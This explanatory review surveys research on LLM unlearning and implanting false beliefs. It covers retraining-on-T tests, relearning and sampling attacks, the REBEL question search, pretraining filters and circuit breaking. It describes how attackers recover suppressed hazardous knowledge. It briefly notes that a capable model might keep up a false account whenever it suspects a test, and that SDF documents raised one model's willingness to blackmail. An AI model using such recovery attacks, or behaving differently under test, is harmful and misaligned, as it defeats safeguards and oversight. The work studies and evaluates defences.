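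The experiment is limited evidence about unlearning. It covers one model and one training environment, and the implanted belief is an evaluation of a practice rather than a fact like a temperature or a date. The documents also made the model more willing to commit blackmail before any reinforcement learning, although leaving out the blackmail scenario did not change the main result. The experiment does show that a model can pass the behavioural tests of belief depth while its later learning follows the older association.

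### A false fact supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every falsehood. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and each document follows a tag that states its fact. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag and check whether the model treats it as its own knowledge.

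The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about facts it had not trained on rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On some indirect questions, the model came close to one trained by SDF on the specific fact. It was less consistent in maintaining the falsehood when questions presupposed the truth or users insisted that it was wrong.

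Sutradhar and Roger looked for internal evidence with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into the words they make more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but faint when the new model processed one in the tag. In a model trained by SDF on one falsehood, they were likewise faint for that falsehood and prominent for others. This suggests that SDF models don't internally label the implanted claim as false, though a method that relies on particular words could miss doubts represented in another form.

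The researchers then used reinforcement learning to penalize any mention of the tag as a source. The belief rate rose further and matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But the model could have earned the same reward by learning not to mention the tag, without believing the fact any more than before. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this possibility, which makes the belief rate after that stage hard to interpret. The method also wouldn't suit unlearning, because whoever writes the prompt can leave out the tag.

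### Why well-known facts are hard to overwrite

Models hold implanted falsehoods most deeply when they concern events after the knowledge cutoff, where the model has no truth to overwrite. Unlearning always starts from a truth the model has already learned, often from many independent texts. The subtle and egregious false claims best resemble this situation, and the adversarial probe could tell them apart from real knowledge.

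Before writing any training documents, a developer can partly predict how hard a false claim will be to implant. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions containing the true and the false answer and measured the probability it gave the false one. That probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in success between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from one to ten predicted success much less well.

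How well an implanted falsehood holds up therefore depends on the kind of knowledge it replaces. An obscure laboratory detail that appears in a handful of papers may be about as easy to replace as the chemistry of Roman concrete. The basic design of a crude weapon, which appears all over the web, is closer in difficulty to the law of gravity. Wang and colleagues' jailbroken models almost always gave false instructions for four hazardous subjects, but the model trained on inverse-cube gravity also scored high on a similar measure, Open-Ended Belief. An attacker could apply a harder test by giving the instructions back to the model, attributing them to another model with false beliefs, and asking what is wrong with them. The attacker would not need to know the right answer, and this test was enough to expose the false law of gravity.

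A falsehood closer to the truth is more plausible but may be less protective. A model would probably accept 360°F as the standard temperature for cakes more readily than 450°F, but anyone who baked at 360°F would still get a decent cake.

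## Testing whether the information is still in the weights

With either approach, developers know only how the model responds to certain prompts and have to infer from this what the weights contain.

### Why output tests cannot settle the question

Testing a model's other abilities can rule out general damage as the cause of a low score, but it can't show whether a fact was removed or only hidden.

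Prompting can show that a fact is still in the weights, but not that it has been removed. If a jailbreak brings back a fact that the prompt didn't supply, the weights must have contained it. Even if a thousand jailbreaks fail, the next one might still work. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, which resisted many automated attacks, but people later got past it with prompts they wrote by hand.

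Probes can miss facts that are still in the weights. They found almost nothing in RMU models, although successful jailbreaks showed that the facts were still there. Membership inference tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a fact.

### Why relearning speed has no clear baseline

Researchers have also finetuned unlearned models on the forgotten facts and measured how quickly the answers return. A fast return suggests that the facts were still in the weights, but the finetuning itself also teaches them. Suppose a model gives 1948 as the WHO's founding year after 50 training steps. This is evidence that the year was still in the weights only if a model that had never known it would need more steps, and for knowledge from pretraining there is usually no such model to compare with. Some methods are also designed to slow finetuning down,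 which would make hidden information look removed.

The result also depends heavily on the finetuning setup. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), finetuning recovered nothing when the steps were too small and destroyed the model when they were too large. Three of the five optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes) tested recovered nothing useful. Some models looked robust when the attacker trained only on retained material, but most of the forgotten content returned when the attacker also had examples of it.

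Finetuning can even raise the score by repairing a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B with 26.3 percent general accuracy. Relearning raised this to 54.5 percent and increased accuracy on the forgotten questions by 16.5 points. At least part of that gain came from the model regaining its general ability to answer questions. Among models that had not collapsed, those that seemed to have forgotten most thoroughly regained the most accuracy on the forgotten questions.

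### Retraining on some facts to recover others

RTT avoids the problem of reteaching by testing the model on facts that the finetuning leaves out. It requires facts independent of one another. Two of Deeb and Roger's examples are that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning one year doesn't help anyone work out the other.

The developer unlearns the whole collection, which is then split at random into two parts, T and V. An attacker receives the unlearned model and the correct answers for T, finetunes the model on them, and asks it the questions in V. If the model now answers those correctly, the finetuning must have undone something that kept it from using what it already knew, since finetuning on T can't have taught it the answers to V. For example, a model that has learned to avoid giving correct dates may stop avoiding them altogether after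 being finetuned on the correct dates in T.

Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E_(V,T)[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))].

Here θ stands for the original weights, and U_{T∪V} is the procedure that unlearns both T and V. The attacker modifies the unlearned model using only T, and the score is the modified model's accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker tries to maximize this score, and the developer tries to find an unlearning method that keeps the maximum low. RTT is one such attack. A better attack might recover more, so a low score under RTT doesn't prove that the mutual information between weights and answers is zero.

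They summarize the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT).

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 66 percent after retraining and the original reaches 75 percent. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 0.88.

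Guessing among four options already gives a rate of 25/75, or 0.33, so zero is not a realistic target. Subtracting those 25 points from both scores in the first example gives 41/50, or 0.82, which better estimates how much of the original advantage over guessing has returned.

### The datasets and the procedure

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B with four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | Retain set |
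|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions from groups of subjects with little in common | Pretraining | Other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions from WMDP with little overlap | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Finetuning | MMLU subjects |

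WMDP needed heavy filtering because many of its questions draw on the same fact or test a skill. The researchers started with 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity and kept 785. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four as T and one as V.

They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, since removing a fact should remove it in every format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value. For RTT, they tried six learning rates and made six passes through T. They kept the best accuracy on V and averaged over two choices of V. Because there were few questions, the results are uncertain by up to about 5.5 points.

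Keeping the best of many attempts favours the attacker slightly. In a control experiment, a model that had never seen the random birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy after the same retraining, a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. This also confirms that the birthdays in T reveal almost nothing about those in V.

### What came back

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers (RIA). RIA is Deeb and Roger's name for training on wrong multiple-choice options written out as statements. For example, the RIA training texts would date the start of Juan Carlos's reign to 1971, 1973 and 1978.

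RIA, a simple form of false-fact training, was tested in the same way as the methods meant to remove knowledge. On pretrained facts, neither approach removed much. The result doesn't show which removed more, because the 88 percent is only a lower bound for all three methods. RIA had also lowered accuracy less before the retraining. A method that barely changes the model will get a high recovery rate even if the retraining does nothing, so the rate needs to be read alongside the initial drop. Limiting the RIA training to the words that state the year made no significant difference.

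Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem either. On the Years dataset, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often worked even when they dropped the retain loss, so the need to protect other knowledge can't be the main reason the methods leave facts behind. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had released.

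The results for the random birthdays were different. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and RIA were below 35 percent. That is close to the floor, because the control model's 31.2 percent would already give a rate of a little over 30 percent if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. These two methods may have removed most of the birthdays, or at least made them unrecoverable by this attack.

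In an earlier version of the experiment, RTT had recovered the information, but some names in that dataset appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the dataset and the result reversed.

They suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. Random birthdays may also be easier to erase because they are unconnected to anything else the model knows, although the exact years of historical events have little to do with one another either, and those came back. With only one finetuned dataset, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. But it casts doubt on tests such as TOFU, whose facts also come from finetuning. A method that seems thorough on such tests may leave much more behind when removing facts learned in pretraining.

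### What RTT can miss

RTT works when the same change hides many facts. If unlearning hid each fact with a separate change, for example in a different layer, training on T might not affect V. The test would then suggest that the information had been removed when it was still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case of this kind. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the first half on random birthdays until the model answered 98 percent correctly, which put the knowledge in the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set, so the second half had to suppress some birthdays but not others of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 percent on the others. RTT quickly restored accuracy on the unlearned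 ones to 83 percent. This result is encouraging for the test, although facts might be harder to recover from a model whose layers were not trained separately in this way.

A model that truly resisted finetuning would be a more serious problem. A developer could teach it to reveal a fact only to someone with a password, and RTT would not detect the fact. Deeb and Roger had no method for making such a model. They tested RepNoise, which tries to block finetuning by adding noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. After a wider search for training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from finetuning the original model.

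RTT doesn't test for skills such as programming, because they can't be divided into independent facts and training on half of the material could teach the model about the rest. RTT also takes more compute than an ordinary benchmark because it involves repeated finetuning.

RTT may be too strict in some respects. If someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model and left a gap of exactly the right shape, a few facts about the books might let the model fill in the others, even though it stored none of them directly. But an attacker could exploit that gap too. For instance, if a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, a few corrections would teach the model to reverse the rest. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, though that is difficult to establish.

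Later researchers have used RTT to evaluate new methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies it to Years and WMDP-Deduped, while *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) uses WMDP-Deduped and Random Birthdays, the dataset on which older methods already did well. Both measure recovery as a difference rather than a ratio. If accuracy rises from 30 to 66 percent after retraining and the original model reaches 75, the difference is 36 points, while Deeb and Roger's rate is 66/75, or 0.88. Scores from different papers can't be compared without checking which measure each paper uses.

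### A true-or-false test for implanted beliefs

In 2025, Roger proposed a concrete version of the finetuning test that Wang and colleagues suggest for SDF. A developer would implant 100 false facts in a model, use 50 of them to finetune it to tell true claims from false ones, and test it on the other 50. If the false facts have replaced the truth, the training should not help the model with the other 50. If the model still stores the truth, or has stored the false facts in a recognizably different way, it should learn to identify the other 50 as false.

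With 50 true-or-false questions, guessing gives a score between about 36 and 64 percent in roughly 95 percent of attempts. If a model identified 45 of the 50 falsehoods, the implant would have failed the test, even if the model had asserted all 50 in ordinary conversation. A score near 50 percent would be good evidence that the implant worked, though the caveat about RTT and facts hidden one by one also applies here.

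This is a harder test than telling a model that it may hold false beliefs and asking it to think carefully. With a prompt, researchers can only ask the model to try, whereas finetuning directly rewards it for finding the falsehoods. Roger thought the prompting tests gave decent evidence about the fairly weak models in the 2025 experiments. He doubted they could be trusted for powerful models that understand their situation, because such a model might keep up the false account whenever it suspected a test. He expected the 2025 SDF models to fail the finetuning test, just as the models trained on incorrect answers had failed RTT.

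As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run Roger's test. The adversarial probe of Slocum and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't change the model, and finetuning could also use signals that a linear probe misses. Roger's prediction looks reasonable for the subtle and egregious claims, which the probe could already distinguish from real knowledge. It is less clear whether the prediction holds for claims about events after the knowledge cutoff.

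Sutradhar and Roger have already trained one model on thousands of false facts, so implanting many facts at once is no longer the main obstacle. Their model would not be a direct substitute, though, because its beliefs depend on the prompt. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small student project by Le-Cascarino, examined whether further training can reverse beliefs implanted with SDF, but it used only 34 questions, so its results support only tentative conclusions.

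### Recoverable or destructive

Research since 2025 has mostly tested weight-level methods, and much of it recovers answers without changing the weights. In September 2025, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined which words in a question a model relies on. They removed one word at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became:

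C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x∖{x_i}, y).

LP is the average log probability of the words in answer y, given question x, and x∖{x_i} is the question without word x_i. A large positive C means x_i was important for the answer.

One question was about the pay rise that nurses in Scotland's health service accepted from April 2023. The original model correctly answered "6.5 percent". The unlearned model answered "7 percent" and no longer relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Across six unlearning methods, models still relied on the right words in 69.6 percent of the news questions they could answer after unlearning, but in only 35.4 percent of those they could not answer. The gap was much smaller on WMDP, 24.3 percent versus 18.0 percent.

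If unlearning only weakens the link between the important words and the answer, drawing attention to those words might restore it. The researchers added short instructions to draw the model's attention to them and recovered, on average, 51.2 percent of the forgotten answers about news, 30.7 percent for the Harry Potter books and 54.4 percent for WMDP. These figures are shares of the answers the model had lost, so they aren't comparable with Deeb and Roger's recovery rate. The WMDP figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers tried different combinations of words, and a model that keeps changing its choice among four options will sometimes pick the right one by chance.

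Training for longer made the answers harder to recover but damaged the models. Zhang and colleagues saved each model at five points during unlearning and compared the share of recoverable answers with the share of irrelevant or meaningless replies. With NPO plus a retain term, the share of recoverable answers was high at first, but later the share of irrelevant or meaningless replies became high instead. Models trained with RMU were less likely to collapse, but more training did little to reduce recovery. No method made both shares small at the same point. They attribute the collapse to losses that penalize every word in the forget set, including words such as "when" and "get" that are necessary in all kinds of text.

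### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks have the model choose its most probable word at every step, which gives the same answer each time. Deployed chatbots usually sample among several likely words, so an answer that is unlikely on one attempt may appear after many. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk as

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where S₁ to S_k score how much each of k sampled answers reveals. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fact that appears in 1 percent of answers has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in 128.

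The researchers sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated the expected result for fewer attempts. The table shows their results on TOFU with a Llama model with one billion weights. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO, and RULE is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Score for 1 answer | Best score among 128 answers | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
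| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO's score of 0.745 on TOFU overstates its leak, because a retrained model that never saw these facts still scores 0.622. The real leak is the excess over the retrained model, which is about 0.12 for NPO and 0.26 for the original model, so NPO keeps nearly half of the original advantage. Some of the retrained model's successes are lucky guesses, and the automatic scoring may also make mistakes. In one example, a news article reported that bus route 666 would be renumbered 669, and a model retrained without the article still produced 669 within 64 attempts.

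RULE samples answers during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set, much like the bootstrapping method of Li and colleagues. It nearly eliminates the leaks, but its score of 0.041 is far below the retrained model's, which suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers. This table doesn't show whether RTT would bring the facts back.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leaks grew most when the sampling settings allowed less likely words. Once the first word of a hidden answer appeared, the model often produced the rest with high confidence. On WMDP, models unlearned with RMU leaked more as more samples were drawn, whereas those unlearned with NPO showed no leak because their free-form answers were gibberish.

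### Searching for a better question

An attacker can also improve the question after each attempt, instead of repeating it as sampling does. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, February 2026) automated this. A second language model writes variations of a question, a scoring procedure rates how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals, and the best variations become the starting point for the next round. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each approach obtained the answer.

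| Unlearning method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP biology, plain question | WMDP biology, 1,000 samples | WMDP biology, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on "I don't know" | 0.5 | 3.25 | 22 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| Preference training towards another answer | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30 | – | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
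| SimNPO | 2 | 45.25 | 60 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 | – | – | – |

The method in the second row is the closest to belief-level unlearning because it trains the model to prefer a different answer of the same kind. Plain questions almost never elicited the original answer, but the search did in 30 percent of cases. The method uses single replacement answers rather than the thousands of documents in SDF, so a fuller false account might hold up better.

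These figures probably overstate how much information the models retain. The model that writes the questions receives the correct answer, which a real attacker would not have, and can steer the target towards it. It is instructed not to include the answer in its questions, but sometimes does. In one published example, the fact to be recovered is that a fictitious author grew up in Karachi, and the rewritten questions mention her childhood in Karachi. The multiple-choice results are even easier to inflate. If each rewording merely produced a new random choice among four options, 17 versions would be enough to get the right answer 99 percent of the time, and REBEL can try more than 4,000.

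The published results don't include a control model that never learned the facts, so they can't show how much of REBEL's success comes from steering. They are stronger evidence that simple tests can mislead about which unlearning method is safer. On WMDP, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar accuracy and relearned the material similarly, but REBEL succeeded much more often against NPO. On TOFU, it succeeded more often against SimNPO. Rybak and colleagues conclude that resistance to this kind of search has to be measured separately.

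### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Other work examines how far unlearning changes a model internally and whether further training can undo it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies the results by whether the model also loses knowledge it should keep and whether brief finetuning restores what it lost. Ideally, the forgetting is irreversible and limited to the target knowledge.

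In one experiment, Yi-6B received a series of 100 unlearning requests covering research abstracts and computer code. With small gradient ascent steps, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 16.8 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 14.4 percent on the retain set. The model seemed ruined, but finetuning it on the forget set brought the scores back to 80.8 and 65.2 percent. With steps ten times as large, both scores fell to zero, and finetuning raised them only to about 2 percent. Training on random replacement tokens, a cruder method related to false-fact training, gave the same pattern. With small steps, accuracy on the forget set fell to 0.4 percent and returned to 80.5 percent after finetuning. With large steps, it recovered only to 4.3 percent.

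Accuracy before relearning is therefore a poor indicator of whether a collapse is permanent. The researchers found a better indicator in how far unlearning had moved each layer's activations along the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary. The average distance was about 10 for the collapse that finetuning reversed and about 133 for the permanent one.

Relearning on the forget set lacks the baseline that RTT was designed to provide. The recovered model did slightly better on the forgotten material than the original, so the finetuning must have taught it something or improved how it used what it knew. Performance on the retain set also recovered strongly, although the finetuning did not include that set, and this is clearer evidence that small steps had left most of the model's knowledge intact.

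Xu and colleagues also found a case where forgetting appeared irreversible without being catastrophic. They combined gradient difference with a technique that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and finetuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, and the attacker had no forgotten examples to train on. In their main experiments, finetuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

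The choice of data matters in the same way for RMU-style methods. *Beyond Forgetting* found that a small number of related examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Finetuning on biology material also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology examples can't teach a model about computer attacks, so this resembles an RTT result with biology as T and cybersecurity as V. It suggests that the unlearning had suppressed both subjects through a shared mechanism.

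Some newer methods hold up better in ordinary use. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested JensUn++ by unlearning four topics one after another in three models. The later rounds of unlearning did not bring the earlier topics back. This result is useful for a developer who expects a steady stream of deletion requests, but the test is much milder than letting an attacker finetune the model on part of a forgotten topic.

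## Keeping content out of training, and adding false documents on top

The methods described so far try to remove content that a model has already learned. A developer can instead keep the content out of the training data. A model that never trained on the content meets both the retraining standard and the information standard, so it is the natural benchmark for removal. Such a model is expensive to produce, because the developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining starts.

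### How a pretraining filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights to have as little "biothreat proxy knowledge" as possible, their term for the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

Their pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, too many for a large model to check one by one, so they filtered it in two stages. The first stage searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and flagged any document containing at least two. The rest, about 92 percent of the collection, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each flagged document contained proxy knowledge, and the researchers excluded those above a cutoff of about 1 percent. The full pipeline added less than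 1 percent to the compute needed for training.

The list caught 98 percent of the labelled proxy documents, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. In the more varied of two test sets, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged contained proxy knowledge.

Each model was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion, the annealing phase, added scientific papers and question-and-answer material. One model's training data was unfiltered. In both phases, the strong filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8 or 9 percent of the documents. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but also used the classifier in the second, where it removed about 5 percent.

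### What the filtered models still got right

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and requires no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other language models only the answer options and discarded the 405 questions that all three got right, which left 868. They also built a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which doesn't show the model the options together. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

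| Model | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed (%) | Cloze test (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test but scored nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. Remaining shortcuts may explain this advantage, since it nearly disappears when the model can't compare the options, but some real knowledge may also have slipped past the filter. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores, because training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice examples improved each by only about two points.

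Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger and had far more training, scores 65 percent on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment shows that a filter can keep a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge, but it doesn't show how well filtering would work for much more capable models.

### Circuit breaking and resistance to finetuning

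O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method from Zou et al. (2024) that works on a finished model and resembles RMU. Let a be the original model's activations for a harmful text at some layer, and a′ those of the model in training. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA add-ons until the similarity

cos(a, a′) = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ · ‖a′‖)

is close to zero, which means that the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If a is (3, 4), for example, (−4, 3) would do, because 3 · (−4) + 4 · 3 = 0. As in RMU, a second term protects the activations for harmless text. But circuit breaking has no common target point and only has to turn each harmful text's activations away from their own old direction. One variant adds latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations to bring the unwanted behaviour back and trains the model to withstand this.

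In ordinary tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on cloze questions. The difference was much clearer under finetuning. The researchers trained the models on the papers in WMDP's forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, whereas Deeb and Roger's attacks ran for at most 1,570 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps.

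This attack teaches the models the forbidden material, so a second attack is more informative about what the weights already contained. The researchers finetuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered subject. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. By the same reasoning as in RTT, the circuit-broken models' weights must still have contained the answers, which is unsurprising because circuit breaking relies on LoRA add-ons.

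The filtered models also provide the baseline that relearning tests usually lack. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then compare how quickly it relearns the material with how quickly the filtered model learns it for the first time.

But filtering doesn't prevent a model from learning the subject later. The finetuning attacks took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker with the right papers could train for much longer.

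### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model can use a fact that was missing from its training data if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the forget set. They tested the models with and without the relevant abstract, and the filtered models did well when they had it. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed, although the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool without the model.

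Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the processing of text on the subject, including in the prompt. Models with both defences did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. They also withstood two other attacks better than models with only a filter. One puts 16 solved questions in the prompt, and the other perturbs the model's activations to elicit correct answers. But no model withstood an attacker who finetuned it and then supplied the abstract. Finetuning probably removes the effect of circuit breaking, and the filter never stopped the model from using the abstract.

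The model's ability to use supplied information can benefit a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted biologists the model connected to a database of the missing papers, and give everyone else the model without the database.

### Rewritten papers in late training

If a model that lacks the knowledge is harder to retrain, a model with false knowledge might be harder still. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea and cited the SDF unlearning experiment as a successful precedent.

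The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in WMDP's forget set in two ways. In the weak corruption, it replaced advanced details, such as numbers and the names of genes and organisms, with false ones that a layperson wouldn't notice. The example in its instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped. In the strong corruption, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information with school vocabulary about the parts of a cell, even if the result made little sense. In the example for the strong corruption, anthrax comes from a "mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing phase of models with the strong filter.

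Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. Models trained on the false papers seemed to learn the real knowledge slightly more slowly during finetuning, but only on multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, the false papers were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that the false papers made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests. This could affect even the cloze test if a model learns which phrases sound like plausible biology. The second is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the false details didn't form a coherent account that a model could come to believe.

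A third possibility is that the weakly corrupted papers restored some true biology that the filter had removed from the training set. For the weak corruption, Claude was instructed to preserve common knowledge and change only material at college level or above. A model could use such background knowledge to rule out wrong answers.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried false training as a defence against jailbreaks in two chat models with 1.7 billion weights. They had Claude rewrite answers to harmful requests to sound helpful but give wrong instructions, then trained the models on the results. This was also largely ineffective. The test had no multiple-choice shortcuts, because another language model graded the written answers for correctness and detail. But it shared the other suspected weakness, because Claude again rewrote each text separately.

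### Why the result may differ from the SDF experiment

Wang and colleagues' SDF experiment, in which jailbroken models almost always gave false instructions, seems to conflict with this negative result, but the two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | SDF on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Rewritten papers of O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A finished model | A model still in training on filtered data |
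| Source of the false details | A shared universe context for each topic | Separate rewriting of each paper |
| Scope | Four narrow topics | More than 24,000 papers across a field |
| Kind of text | Many types of document | Scientific papers |
| Place in training | Finetuning at the end | Mixed into the last 50 billion tokens |
| Measure of success | The model gives the false account | The model fails to pick the true answer |

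The last row alone could account for much of the conflict. Suppose a rewritten paper replaces the name of a gene with an invented one, and the model learns it. WMDP's four answer options were written before the paper was altered and won't include the invented name, so the model must choose among them and may fall back on its general knowledge of biology. It could firmly believe the falsehood and still score no worse. Wang and colleagues include the false answer as an option in their own multiple-choice tests, but they never finetuned their models on true documents to see how quickly the models relearned the truth.

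The missing universe context is another strong candidate explanation. If one rewritten paper describes a bacterium as cone-shaped and another as spiral, no single belief fits both, and the model may learn only that such papers discuss shapes. That would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding about consistency. They also needed thousands of documents for a single claim, whereas a detail that Claude invents for one paper may never appear again. The false papers may also have been too diluted. One copy of the original forget set is about 150 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the annealing phase, while SDF uses synthetic documents alone or mixes them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

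The starting model is a less likely explanation. The filtered model had little true knowledge for the false papers to displace, so their claims should have been easier to implant. Its size shouldn't have been an obstacle either, since Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models with as few as one billion weights.

Neither study tested filtering a subject out of pretraining and then adding thousands of documents written from one shared false account of it. A test would need both open-ended questions about the false account and an attack that finetunes the model on the truth. Until someone runs that test, the negative result is evidence against rewriting papers one at a time, but much weaker evidence against SDF itself.

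### Filtering whole documents at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of Anthropic's pretraining data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33 percent. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss.

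The model trained on filtered data therefore kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing. The researchers had chosen their classifier from six candidates, partly by testing them on machine-written examples of harmful and harmless text. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on those examples but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. When they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the machine-written examples. They left resistance to finetuning for future work.

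### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard an entire web article about growing vegetables in water, even if only one sentence mentions E. coli and salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of their models while preserving biology.

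A small classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to computer security. The researchers then tried two kinds of filtering. Loss masking leaves the text intact but drops the medical tokens from the loss:

L = −Σ_i m_i · log π_θ(d_i | d₁, …, d_{i−1}),

where m_i is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still processes the medical words as context but gets no reward for predicting them. Token removal goes further and also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never processes them at all.

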